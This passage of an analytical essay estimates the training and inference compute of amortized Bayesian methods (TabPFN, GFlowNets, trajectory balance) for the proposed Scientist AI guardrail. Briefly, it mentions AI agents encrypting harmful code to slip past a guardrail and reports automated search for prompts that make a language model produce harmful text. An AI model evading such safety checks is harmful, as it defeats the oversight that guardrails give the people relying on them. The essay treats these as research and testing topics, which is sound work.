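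This is only partly reassuring for a system meant to reason about everything, because computer programs and mathematical proofs are deterministic, and many physical laws nearly are. A lot of evidence can also produce extreme probabilities. If ten independent witnesses are each right 90% of the time and all agree, they shift the odds by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

A guardrail would also face questions chosen by others, including AI agents trying to get harmful programs past it. An agent could encrypt the harmful part of a program, which would turn an ordinary safety check into something close to the one-way-function problem. Bengio and colleagues accept that a finite network "cannot compute the most accurate answer for every possible query". For adversarial questions, they suggest using more computation at run time or refusing to answer. Refusal is safe here, but plenty of harmless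 software also contains encrypted parts, and a guardrail that blocked all of it would be hard to use.

### When limited compute changes the answer

Limited compute can also change how probable the system rates different theories. For broad theories of the world, a theory's score depends on a likelihood that is a sum over many unobserved variables, and the 2025 plan would use the inference machine to estimate that sum. If a theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, the machine will tend to miss the few outcomes that the theory makes probable. Bengio and colleagues expect it to underestimate the likelihood in such cases, which would lower the theory's posterior probability.

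They give the equations of quantum physics as an example. The equations work well for small physical systems but require too much computation for large molecules, so the system would come to use the approximate rules of chemistry instead. For still larger physical systems, it would use biology.

Missing most of a theory's likelihood could change predictions a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose quantum physics and a chemical rule of thumb have equal priors, and the data have a likelihood of 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The posterior probability of quantum physics is then 2/3. If the machine finds only a tenth of the first likelihood, it compares 0.08 with 0.4, and the probability of quantum physics drops to 1/6. Suppose also that the probability that a new compound is explosive is 0.9 under quantum physics and 0.05 under the rule of thumb. The correct posterior average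 is about 0.62, but the machine would answer about 0.19.

The shift will usually do little harm, because chemistry is a good approximation to quantum physics. It can do harm when chemistry, which takes less computation, disagrees with quantum physics. This is most likely in unfamiliar situations, where people would most want a guardrail to detect a hazard.

It is debatable whether the target is still the posterior that the proponents first promised. With unlimited compute it is, since the estimated likelihood would eventually rise to 0.8. With any finite budget, the system approximates a different distribution, in which theories lose weight if they take a lot of compute to use. Bengio and colleagues describe this as implicit regularization, a pressure towards simpler solutions, and say that the choice of theory should depend on the context. Human scientists do much the same. But the 2026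 design targets the exact posterior, with no penalty for theories that need more compute, and by that standard the 0.19 is wrong. An estimate of T is of little use until it is clear which of the two distributions the network is supposed to approximate.

Preferring theories that are quick to check wouldn't get around the hardness results. Each arrangement of the coins in the sealed box is a theory that a computer can check almost instantly, and the hard part is finding the arrangements that work and adding up their weights. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no network of feasible size can be guaranteed to be accurate on every question, however long it trains. The theorems don't set a minimum amount of computation for being accurate on most of the questions people actually ask. That amount depends on how often those questions resemble the branching tree and how often they resemble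 the box.

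## What has amortization cost where training examples can be simulated?

The hardness results don't rule out networks that do well on particular families of questions, and researchers have trained many of them. The most successful ones learn from simulated samples. These are the best evidence for the claim about cost, because they are trained in the same form as a language model is pretrained, and the cost of training some of them is known.

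### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and the other half land heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times, gets three heads and wants the probability of a fourth. The prior times the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625 for a fair coin and 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645 for a biased one, so the posterior probability that the coin is biased is about 0.854. The posterior predictive probability of another head is 0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

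A network can learn this number without anyone applying Bayes' rule. A program draws a coin at random, simulates four tosses, gives the network the first three and trains it to predict the fourth. The training loss is the *log loss*, −log of the probability the network gave the actual outcome. In 1,000 simulated runs, about 427 start with three heads, and about 359 of those continue with a fourth. The network receives the same input in all 427, so it outputs the same probability for each. The probability with the lowest total loss is the observed frequency, 359/427, which is again 0.84.

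The argument works for any prior. Let D be the data that the network receives, x a new case and y its outcome. Each theory t turns up in a share P(t) of all runs and produces D in a share P(D | t) of those. Among the runs that produced D, the theories therefore appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If the choice of x carries no information about the theory, the outcome y occurs in these runs with probability

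p(y | D, x) = Σₜ P(t | D) × P(y | x, t)

This is the posterior predictive. If the network's probabilities are q(y | D, x), its average loss on the same runs is

−Σ p(y | D, x) log q(y | D, x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of p, is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have. KL(p ‖ q) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only the KL term, so the loss is lowest when q is the posterior predictive. Researchers call a network trained this way a *prior-data fitted network*.

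The loss can get close to its minimum before the network has learned to average over theories. In the runs that start with three heads, a network that ignores the tosses and always answers 0.7 has an average loss of 0.491. One that assumes the more probable coin and answers 0.9 has a loss of 0.454, and the posterior predictive has a loss of 0.437. About two thirds of the improvement comes from finding the best theory, and the rest from accounting for uncertainty about it. Stopping training too early may therefore produce a network that predicts fairly well but is overconfident.

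It also matters which questions the simulator produces. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, explain that a rule that is optimal for every dataset also minimizes the average loss, however the datasets are weighted. The mix of training questions therefore doesn't change the optimum for a network flexible enough to represent that rule. A smaller network has to trade accuracy on some questions for accuracy on others, and tends to do best on those that appear often in training.

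Pretraining a language model has a similar structure, with documents in place of simulated datasets. The opening of a document is evidence about its source, such as a cookbook or a court. A model with the lowest possible log loss would predict the next word by averaging over the possible sources, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This is one explanation of *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. It supports Bengio's view that ordinary training can produce Bayesian predictions. But these predictions are about what a source will write next, not whether it is true.

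### Predictions from tables

The largest test of prior-data fitted networks is TabPFN, a series of networks that make predictions from tables. A table might have one row per patient, with columns for test results and a diagnosis, and the task is to predict new patients' diagnoses. The usual approach is to train a new model on each table. TabPFN takes the whole table as input and predicts the missing entries without further training.

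Its prior consists of structural causal models, in which each variable depends on its causes and some noise, as in the lawn example. To make a training table, a program draws the number of rows and columns, generates a random causal graph, fills in the variables from causes to effects and picks one as the target. Training then works as in the coin example. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as repeatedly drawing datasets from the prior and optimizing the network to predict held-out samples.

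The first TabPFN, from 2022, handled about 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The newest version, *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs team, 2026), released in May 2026, handles up to a million rows with 200 columns. It has 53 million parameters for classification and 58 million for regression, compared with 176 billion for the language model BLOOM. Prior Labs trained it on more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, or roughly 150,000 tokens per parameter. This is possible because the simulator can keep generating new examples.

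The most useful figures on training compute are in *TAFFY* (2026), which starts from TabICLv2, the architecture that Prior Labs adapted for TabPFN-3. A training step takes 7.01 seconds on 64 AMD MI210 GPUs, so the planned 25,000 steps would take about 49 hours, or 3,114 GPU-hours. A variant that passes the data through one part of the network four times would take 5,611 GPU-hours. According to Zammit-Mangion and colleagues, BLOOM took over a million GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the GPUs differ, but training a network for posterior prediction on tables seems to take well under 1% of BLOOM's training compute.

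Using the network is also fast. On one H100 GPU, TabPFN-3 processes a table of a million rows in about 107 seconds. If the software stores the intermediate results, each further prediction takes between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds in batches of 100. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), on the previous generation, reports that the time grows linearly with the number of rows to predict. It grows faster with the number of rows in the table, because the network compares those rows with one another, so doubling them takes up to four times as much compute.

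The per-query alternative is to tune a conventional model for each table. On 13 tables with up to a million rows, the Prior Labs team compared TabPFN-3 with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method, which they tuned for eight hours per table. TabPFN-3 was more accurate on average. By default it combines eight runs of the network, which would take about 14 minutes on the largest tables. If an hour of tuning counts the same as a GPU-hour, and if training took about as long as in *TAFFY*, the break-even formula gives

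N* = 3,114 / (8 − 0.24) ≈ 400 tables

If training TabPFN-3 took ten times as much compute, the break-even figure would be about 4,000. That is still small for software with more than three million downloads, even if many of those downloads were never used. Unlike most of the earlier break-even estimates, this one needs no adjustment for a less accurate network.

These benchmarks measure how well the network predicts real outcomes, not how closely it matches the posterior under its own prior, which nobody can compute for tables of this size. A network could beat tuned trees and still be some way from that posterior, as the network in *LinearPFN* was on small linear problems.

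The quality of the prior limits the quality of the predictions, and improving it has taken several years. TabPFN-2.5 did badly on rapidly oscillating functions, so the developers added better examples of them to the simulator. They also added spatial patterns, changes over time and cases where new rows differ systematically from old ones. A network benefits from these changes only if it trains on the new examples, so the changes add to T. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a rival model, TabFM, trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, compared with millions for the original TabPFN.

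Training on real data is sometimes more effective than improving the prior. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training an earlier version of TabPFN on real tables and got better predictions on 29 small datasets. In forecasting, the version of TabPFN-3 adapted for time series came second on a benchmark of 100 tasks, behind Chronos-2, which was trained on real-world data. The listed runtime was 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2 and 235 seconds for the TabPFN-3 version.

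The developers could find these weaknesses because real tables include known outcomes, so benchmark scores go up when a change to the simulator helps. A Scientist AI could get the same kind of feedback on questions that someone later settles, but not on most of its latent statements.

### Scientific simulators

In science, the prior and the simulator usually come from an existing theory, such as a model of how a disease spreads. *BayesFlow* (Radev, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) presents software that trains networks on such simulators. One network compresses a dataset into a short list of numbers, and another turns this list into samples from an approximate posterior. After training, inference typically takes well under a second. The paper lists several applications, including a study of mental speed in over a million people, where even a short MCMC run for each person would have taken a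 long time in total.

Zammit-Mangion and colleagues report that networks that output a single best estimate instead of a full posterior take a few minutes to a few hours to train, and that the typical speedup is at least a hundredfold. Their example is NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, a satellite that records about a million light spectra a day, which scientists use to infer the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose the conventional method took one minute per spectrum, the network took a hundredth of that, and training took three hours (180 minutes). The time saved would equal the training time after 180 / 0.99, or about 182 spectra, which the satellite records in 16 seconds.

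The gain can be much smaller for full posteriors on easy problems. Shreshtth and colleagues trained a network to sample from a posterior over two parameters with eight modes. The network took 0.82 seconds per dataset and MCMC took 2.76, so the time saved would make up for one hour of training after about 1,860 datasets. The network found all eight modes, although its divergence from the true posterior was slightly larger than MCMC's (0.273 against 0.254).

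These examples cover a wide range of sciences and mostly support the proponents' claim. Where a fast simulator exists and people have thousands of similar datasets, training takes modest compute, and faster inference on each dataset soon saves more than that. But each network handles only one family of questions about one model. Radev and colleagues call the set of models and datasets that a network can handle without retraining its *scope of amortization*, and the scope of a Scientist AI would be far larger.

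### Correcting the network's answers

Scientists can often correct a network's errors afterwards. DINGO, which uses a network to infer the properties of colliding black holes from gravitational waves, does this with importance sampling. It draws possible values from the network and weights each one by its score divided by its probability under the network. This gives large weights to values that the network produces too rarely, so the weighted draws come closer to the posterior.

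In the wet lawn example, suppose a network proposes only the top two rows of the earlier table: the cloudy day with rain and no sprinkler 90% of the time, and the clear day with the sprinkler and no rain 10% of the time. The weights are 0.324 / 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.18 / 0.1 = 1.8. Reweighting gives the two rows probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357, which are in the correct ratio, and lowers the probability of rain from 0.9 to 0.643. The exact probability of rain is 0.708.

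The remaining error comes from the four rows that the network never proposes. They hold 22% of the posterior, and reweighting cannot recover them. The average weight, which estimates P(data), is 0.504 instead of 0.647, and someone who did not already know the correct value would have no way to notice the error.

A common measure of how well the network did is the *sample efficiency*. For n draws with weights w, it is

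(Σw)² / (n × Σw²)

The efficiency is 1 if all weights are equal and close to 0 if a few draws have nearly all the weight. In the lawn example it is about 0.58, so 1,000 draws are worth roughly 580 draws from the distribution that the weights correct towards. The missing rows do not lower this figure. At an efficiency of 10%, getting the equivalent of 5,000 good draws means making 50,000 and computing a score for each. This is often still much faster than MCMC, and a computer can make the draws in parallel because they don't depend on one another.

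The correction needs a computable score for every draw. General relativity and a model of the detector's noise provide that score for black holes. For broad theories of the world, a Scientist AI would have to estimate the scores with its own inference machine, whose errors could affect both the proposals and the weights.

### When simulation gets expensive

Simulating the training examples can take more compute than training the network. A single processor would need about 11 hours to simulate Pal and Jagannathan's four million radio spectra if each took a hundredth of a second, and nearly eight years if each took a minute. Researchers with a slow simulator therefore have to use fewer examples or many processors.

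A method aimed at one dataset can use its simulations more selectively. Suppose a model has six parameters, with all values equally likely beforehand, and the data narrow each parameter to a tenth of its original range. Only one prior draw in a million then falls in the region that matters. *Sequential* methods use a first round of simulations to find roughly where that region is, then run most of the later simulations inside it. An amortized network has to handle datasets whose regions lie all over the prior, so its training examples must cover the whole space.

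The number of extra simulations this takes depends on how much the network can learn about one region from another. For the eclipsing binary stars mentioned earlier, it took few or no extra simulations. Radev and colleagues still suggest that non-amortized methods may be appropriate when there is only one dataset to analyse.

Shreshtth and colleagues measured how much accuracy suffers when the data differ from those used in training. They trained two kinds of network to estimate the 20 coefficients of a linear relationship. Deep Sets adds up a summary of each data point, while a Set Transformer also compares the points with one another. On test data with ordinary bell-shaped noise, the squared errors were 6.86 for Deep Sets and 1.72 for the Set Transformer. When a fifth of the data points had noise from a second, shifted distribution, the errors rose to 9.99 and 3.36. Bell-shaped noise with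 three times the spread left the errors almost unchanged, so larger noise alone does not explain the increase.

In this test, the networks' 95% intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time, even with the noise that caused the largest errors. Skewed noise made little difference to the Set Transformer. The harm from a mismatch evidently depends on the type of mismatch, which is a problem for a system meant to answer questions about unfamiliar situations.

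Another experiment by Shreshtth and colleagues raises more doubt about the claim, because the training and test data came from the same process. Each dataset had 10 to 30 points and was generated using one of K fixed lists of coefficients. The networks had to infer from the points which list was used.

| Number of theories | Ridge regression, error | Deep Sets, error | Deep Sets, 95% intervals that contain the truth | Set Transformer, error | Set Transformer, 95% intervals that contain the truth |
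|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.25 | 98.0% | 0.04 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 92.8% | 0.10 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 4.82 | 6.24 | 31.5% | 2.37 | 62.3% |

With five theories, both networks did far better than ridge regression, a standard method that fits each dataset separately. With 50 theories, Deep Sets did worse than ridge regression, and both networks were badly overconfident.

The exact posterior would have been easy to compute for a program that knew all 50 lists. It could score each list on ten data points and almost always find the right one, because two of the lists typically give predictions that differ by about 19, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The networks had to learn the lists from examples, and they made 100 passes over their training data regardless of the number of theories. More examples or a longer run might have closed much of the gap. Still, the result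 is a reason not to assume that a training budget large enough for a few theories will be enough for many.

### What a world model could simulate

Suppose LawZero had a generator that produced theories of the world in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It could draw a theory, use it to simulate a situation, and record the answer to a question about that situation. A network trained on such examples with log loss would move towards the posterior predictive, as in the coin example. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues proposed training the inference machine this way. Nobody would have to label the examples or compute the sum over theories. A training step would take about as much compute as a pretraining step for a network of the same size, plus the compute for the simulation.

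The results on tables and scientific simulators support this part of the claim, but they give little indication of how many training steps it would take. Prior Labs used 8 trillion tokens for tables alone, and most tables have a much simpler structure than questions about medicine or politics. A simulator for such questions would also be slower than a random causal graph, since a large network might have to write out each situation in words.

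The inference network would reproduce the generator's errors. If the program in the coin example simulated only fair coins, a network trained on it would output 0.5 after three heads and after thirty. Its training loss would be as low as possible, so training it for longer would not help, and someone would have to change the generator.

TabPFN does not need a posterior generator, because it draws theories from the prior and receives the real data as input. In principle, a Scientist AI could do the same. A program would draw whole worlds from the prior and simulate the texts and measurements each would contain, and the network would learn to answer questions about a world from those records. Minimizing log loss would again train the network toward the posterior predictive, without a separate search for theories.

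This is hopeless in practice. The network would need trillions of words as input for every question, and with TabPFN's kind of attention, a million times as much input takes up to a trillion times as much compute. Also, a random graph with a few dozen variables looks enough like many real tables to be useful for training, but a random world would almost never contain anything like chemistry or the people who write about it.

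The proponents therefore keep the real dataset fixed. This rules out the method that worked for the coins and the tables, because there is only one such dataset and it is not labeled with the theory that produced it. A Scientist AI would have to learn from the scores of theories it proposes, and it can score a theory only after proposing it.

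## What does it cost to find good theories that no dataset contains?

A program samples the theories behind TabPFN's training tables, but a Scientist AI has to search for theories that explain its data, with only their scores as feedback. Methods for training a network on such scores work well on some problems. The compute they need depends mainly on how many poor theories the network has to try before it finds the good ones.

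### Training from a score

A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of choices, and the lawn example shows how it learns to make them. We can simplify the example by adding the scores of rows that differ only in the sky. This leaves three theories of the wet grass: rain alone, with a score of 0.369; the sprinkler alone, with 0.189; and both together, with 0.0891.

The network first chooses whether it rained. If it chooses rain, it also chooses whether the sprinkler was running. If it chooses no rain, the sprinkler must have been running. Let *a* be the probability that the network chooses rain, and *b* the probability that it then chooses no sprinkler. It proposes "rain alone" with probability a × b, "both" with probability a × (1 − b) and "sprinkler alone" with probability 1 − a.

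The network should propose each theory x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the score and Z is the sum of all scores. Z is the same as P(data), which is too large a sum to compute in most real problems. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, avoid computing it by treating Z as one more number for the network to learn. If q(x) is the probability that the network proposes x, the goal becomes Z × q(x) = R(x). The *trajectory-balance loss* is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

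L(x) = (log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

A *trajectory* is one complete series of choices. Computing the loss on a trajectory requires only the probabilities of those choices, one score and the current estimate of Z.

Suppose the loss is zero on all three trajectories. Then

Z × a × b = 0.369

Z × a × (1 − b) = 0.0891

Z × (1 − a) = 0.189

The three probabilities on the left add up to 1, so adding the equations gives Z = 0.6471, the value of P(data) found earlier. The third equation then gives a = 0.708, the posterior probability of rain, and the first gives b = 0.81. With these values, the network proposes each theory with exactly its posterior probability.

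The same argument works for a tree of any size. The probabilities of all complete trajectories add up to 1, so if the loss is zero on every one of them, Z must equal the sum of the scores and each q(x) must equal R(x)/Z. Conversely, if the network samples in proportion to the scores and has the right Z, the loss is zero everywhere. Whitammer and colleagues prove that this also holds for objects that can be built in several orders. For example, a causal graph with three arrows can be drawn in six orders, and the loss compares each order with its share of the score, such as one sixth.

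The loss improved on earlier GFlowNet losses. Whitammer and colleagues report that, in a task with about 10¹⁶ possible drug molecules, training with it was up to five times as fast as with the original GFlowNet loss and produced a more diverse set of molecules.

### Theories the network never tries

The guarantee requires zero loss on every trajectory, including those the network almost never takes. Suppose *a* is 0.999999, b is 0.81 and Z is 0.458. The loss is then practically zero on both trajectories with rain. On "sprinkler alone" it is about 167, but the network proposes that theory only once in a million tries, so the average loss on its own proposals is less than 0.0002. Someone watching this average would think training was nearly finished, although the network almost never proposes a theory with a posterior probability of 29%.

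Bengio and colleagues concede this problem in their 2025 plan. They compare training to a visually impaired person searching for mountains with only an altimeter. Each spot in the landscape is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. If the terrain has a pattern, the searcher can guess where other mountains are. But only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all, and no feasible amount of compute would allow that. The network learns nothing about a theory until it has tried that theory or one similar enough to be informative.

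They also describe a milder problem, in which the network finds the right region of theories but not quite the best theory in it, so that parts of the theory don't fit together. They expect this to be easier to deal with because there are methods for estimating how large such errors are. Those methods don't help when the network misses the region entirely, because there is then no error to measure.

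The number of trials needed to find a good theory depends on whether the scores of bad theories give hints about it. Suppose that a theory consists of 40 yes/no choices and that only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible theories, about 1.1 trillion, is good. If all the others have the same low score, finding the good one at a billion random trials a day takes about 1,100 days on average, and a better network doesn't help because there is no pattern for it to learn. If instead each correct choice raises the score, the search can start with any theory, change one choice at a time and keep the changes that help, which takes about 40 trials. With 50 choices, the search would take about 3,000 years without hints and about 50 trials with them.

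Many problems fall in between. If the 40 choices form four groups of ten, and the score rises only when a whole group is right, trying every combination in each group takes at most 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 trials. Scientific theories often get this kind of partial credit. A model of heart disease that includes smoking but not diet will usually predict better than one that includes neither. But a computer program with one wrong line may predict nothing. Bengio's 2024 proposal allowed programs of any length as theories, so a search through them would involve both cases.

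A test by Whitammer and colleagues shows how much hints can help. The network had to write strings of 120 bits, of which there are more than 10³⁶, and the score rose steadily as a string got closer to the nearest of 60 hidden targets. The network found more targets than the other methods in the comparison, and found them faster, so the size of the space was evidently not a barrier in itself. But a target counted as found once the network came within 28 edits of it, which is a lenient criterion, and the score was useful everywhere in the space.

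### Learning from other proposals

Researchers can compute the trajectory-balance loss for any proposal, whatever its source. If another program supplies "sprinkler alone" just once to the network that always chooses rain, the loss of 167 pushes the network strongly towards the missing theory. Training on proposals that do not come from the current network is called *off-policy* training. It matters here because, as Falet, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Delta-AI*, a network that trains only on its own proposals gets the same average updates from trajectory balance as from the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The new loss alone would therefore not stop such a network from settling on a few modes.

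*Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compares several sources of proposals on a grid designed to mislead the search. The hardest version has four dimensions with 32 positions along each, or about a million cells. The network starts in one corner and moves one step at a time. The highest-scoring cells lie in small regions surrounded by almost worthless ones, and a decoy region in the middle has a moderately good score.

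| Source of the training proposals | Top-scoring cells found |
|---|---|
| The network alone | 16.6 |
| The network with random noise | 24.2 |
| A replay buffer that favours high losses | 46.6 |
| A replay buffer that favours high scores | 120.4 |
| A teacher | 246.6 |

A *replay buffer* stores earlier proposals so that the network can train on them again. This makes better use of a good cell found by chance, but the cell has to be found first. The *teacher* is a second GFlowNet that learns to propose cells where the first has a high loss, especially cells that the first proposes too rarely. Because the teacher is a network, it can generalize to cells that neither network has visited.

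The teacher found about 15 times as many top-scoring cells as the network did alone. But the formula for the score implies that the grid has 1,296 of these cells, so the teacher still missed about 80% of them. Together, the 1,296 cells hold about 95% of the total score, so a perfect sampler would draw almost nothing else. The teacher also barely made the samples more accurate. The distance between the network's distribution and the correct one was 1.634 millionths with the teacher and 1.635 millionths without it. The teacher worked much better on a two-dimensional grid with 65,536 cells, where it reduced the distance by almost half.

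Kim and colleagues also tried sampling problems with continuous variables. On one with 25 peaks in a plane, the distance between the network's samples and true samples was 4.64 when it trained alone and 0.86 when it had a teacher. But sequential Monte Carlo, a per-query method that needs no training, also reached 0.86. In 32 dimensions, the network with a teacher did better, reaching 5.46 against 8.28 for sequential Monte Carlo. A perfect sampler would get about 5.36. This is encouraging for amortization, since theories of the world have many more dimensions than a plane. It is less informative about total compute, because the teacher is another network to train.

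A newer method does part of the search only after someone asks a question. Carter, Elvira and Whitammer (2026), in *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling*, train a small network to improve an importance sampler's proposals as it runs. They report better results than both samplers trained for a single target and adaptive methods without training, provided that the target belongs to the family the network was trained on. Questions to a Scientist AI might form such a family, but the method would then lower T while raising q, the compute needed for each query.

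### More hardware for searching than for learning

Off-policy training also lets researchers divide the work among many processors. A language model generates a text one token at a time, but it can process a finished text for training in a single pass. If the same processors alternate between the two jobs, training has to wait for generation. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025, with Bengio as a coauthor) assigns the jobs to different processors. Most generate and score texts using a slightly outdated copy of the network, and put them in a shared replay buffer. One trains the network on texts from the buffer and periodically sends the others a new copy.

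In the main test, on grade-school mathematics, three GPUs ran the search and one trained the model. The model, which has one billion parameters, improved from 40.3% to 54.6% correct answers in 82 minutes. This was nearly 50 times as fast as the only earlier method with similar accuracy on the same number of GPUs, and 1.5 times as fast as the fastest competing method. On a summarization task, the method was about five times as fast as another asynchronous method.

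Some of the other speedups save time but not compute. One task was to find prompts that make another language model produce harmful text, a test developers use to find weaknesses. With a one-billion-parameter model writing the prompts, the earlier GFlowNet method took 37.4 hours on one GPU, and the new one took 5.7 hours on eight. The new method was 6.6 times as fast but used 45.6 GPU-hours instead of 37.4. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the new method on four GPUs took 6.8 GPU-hours instead of 11.9, although the prompts were less varied. Going from 4 to 64 GPUs raised the total to about 186 GPU-hours and the share of successful prompts from 94.5% to 97.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues think a more efficient buffer would remove much of the slowdown at that scale.

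The proposals also can't be too old. On the summarization task, the trained model beat the reference summaries 82% of the time when half of its training draws were weighted toward the newest proposals, but only 67% of the time when that share was 40%. Old proposals can't fully replace new ones, so the search has to continue as the network improves.

The proponents' own example, Go, has the same uneven division of work. Bengio and colleagues point out that the game's few rules let developers simulate as many training games as their computing power allows, without human examples. But the rules only ensure that the games are legal. Games between players who choose legal moves at random will teach a network little about how champions play, so training itself has to produce the good players. When DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely through self-play, it used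 far more processors to play the games than to update the network.

An estimate of T that counts only updates to the network would miss most of that work. Go is also an easy case because its rules are known and correct, and a computer can determine the result of every game with almost no computation. A Scientist AI would have neither advantage when searching for theories.

### Changing one variable at a time

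The trajectory-balance loss scores only complete proposals. If a theory assigns values to 1,000 variables, the network has to generate all 1,000 values to get one score, and training then has to determine which of them were responsible for that score. Delta-AI tries to avoid this by comparing two proposals that differ in a single variable.

The theories "rain alone" and "both" differ only in the sprinkler. The network's probabilities for them should have the same ratio as their scores. Z cancels from this ratio, as it does in the Metropolis rule. If each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours, nearly everything else cancels too, so the training program needs to process only one variable and its neighbours. With 1,000 variables and four neighbours each, an update could involve about five variables.

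Falet and colleagues prove that a network matches the target distribution exactly if it gets all of these local ratios right. On simulated problems with sharply separated modes, training the network took less time than MCMC chains needed to reach the target distribution. If this were typical, amortization would save time from the first query.

The saving in computation depends on each variable having few neighbours. In the wet lawn example with 30 possible causes, every cause is a neighbour of all the others, so an update would have to involve all of them. Falet and colleagues acknowledge that large neighbourhoods make their method less efficient. They also assume that researchers already know which variables interact. For a Scientist AI, those interactions are part of what a theory has to specify. A local loss could therefore reduce the computation needed to work out a theory's consequences,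 but it does less to help find the theory.

### Starting from what people already know

Bengio and colleagues propose giving the system all existing scientific theories and having it evaluate each one by its prior and likelihood. They say this ensures that the system won't overlook a theory scientists have already proposed, though it doesn't guarantee finding better ones. The Explainer in the 2026 design does much the same with the claims in its data.

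Starting from a good published theory can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the theory gets 30 of the 40 choices in the earlier example right, and the scores still contain no hints. There are about 848 million ways to change exactly ten choices, so at a billion trials a day the search takes less than a day instead of about 1,100. If the theory gets only 20 right, there are about 138 billion ways to change the other 20, and the search takes up to 138 days. The saving is greatest in well-studied fields and shrinks as the true theory gets further from anything people have written down.

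A pretrained language model is a convenient source of such starting points. Hu, Jain and colleagues described an early example in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023). They treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as a latent variable. They scored each line of reasoning by the probability that the original model gave to the question, reasoning and answer together, then trained a copy of the model to propose lines of reasoning in proportion to their scores.

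Most of the reasoning experiments used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The story task used the smaller GPT-2 Large.

| Task | GFlowNet fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Write the missing sentence of a story (rating by GPT-4) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Tell opinion from fact in film reviews, 10 labelled examples | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| The same, 50 labelled examples | 87.7% | 89.7% |
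| Add and subtract 3 numbers | 95.2% | 72.1% |
| Add and subtract 4 numbers | 75.4% | 19.6% |
| Add and subtract 5 numbers, more than in training | 40.7% | 12.8% |

For the arithmetic task, the researchers put 50 worked solutions in the replay buffer and added 1,000 problems with answers but no working. The model could use a calculator for one operation at a time, so it had to learn how to break up a problem. A standard reinforcement-learning method, which seeks the highest score instead of sampling in proportion to it, solved only 30.6% of problems with three numbers. It found texts that scored well but used the calculator incorrectly.

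These results show that score-based training can work on language, sometimes with little labelled data. They provide less evidence about how much computation it takes to find theories from scratch. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. GPT-J's first proposals were already in English because other researchers had pretrained it. Even so, Hu and colleagues call exploration an open problem, particularly for more complicated latent variables.

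The experiments are three years old, and the models were tiny by current standards. Later work by Bartoldson and colleagues sped up training but used even smaller models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Neither paper trained a large model from scratch on scores, which would be the relevant test for T.

Starting from a language model complicates the safety argument, because the mathematical guarantees do not cover a fine-tuned model. In principle, developers could have a pretrained model propose theories and train a separate network from scratch on their scores, because the trajectory-balance loss works with proposals from any source. But the new network would still have to learn everything else it needs. During training, it could also lose modes it had already found.

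### The price of a single score

In the experiments so far, scoring takes little compute. A formula scores a cell in the grid, and one pass through a language model scores a line of reasoning. A broad scientific theory is harder to score because its likelihood is itself an intractable sum. A theory of an epidemic might describe how people infect one another, but the data might consist only of hospital admissions. Finding the probability of those admissions requires adding up the probabilities of all the chains of infection that could have led to them.

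Searching for a good theory is a hard inference problem, and scoring each candidate can be another. Suppose each theory has 30 hidden yes/no variables, so that scoring it exactly means summing over 2³⁰ combinations, which takes about a second. The search with hints needs about 40 trials, so it still finishes within a minute. The search without hints takes 2⁴⁰ seconds on average, or about 35,000 years.

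Sampling takes less compute than the exact sum but may miss the good theories. Suppose that under the correct theory one hidden story in a thousand explains the data perfectly and the rest don't explain them at all. The likelihood is then 0.001. If the program samples 100 stories per theory, it finds no match about 90% of the time and estimates the likelihood as zero. When it finds a single match, it estimates 0.01, which is ten times too high. The search can therefore try the correct theory and reject it, or prefer a worse theory whose estimate was too high by chance. More samples reduce both errors, but the program has to draw them for every theory it tries, including the bad ones.

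The proponents would use the inference machine to estimate this sum. Falet and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They trained a model of handwritten digits with 164 hidden variables alongside a network that inferred those variables from the image. Each needed the other to improve. After 12 hours of training per method, theirs had progressed fastest, ahead of several other amortized methods and a form of MCMC. But they fixed in advance which variables could interact, and they fitted only one model. A Scientist AI would have to do this for many competing theories with different variables, and its inference machine would have to give reasonable estimates for theories it had not been trained on.

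The size of the dataset adds to the computation. Scoring a single theory on every document in a language model's training set would take a complete pass through the data. Pretraining often takes only about one such pass in total, although it also computes gradients. A program can estimate the score from a random sample of documents, but the estimate will be noisier. It can also score a theory only on the observations that the theory is about, which fits the expectation of Bengio and colleagues that each theory will cover only some aspects of the world. This would save more computation for a theory of rust than for a theory of why people lie, which would apply to a large part of the dataset.

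## What does it cost to keep every plausible theory in the samples?

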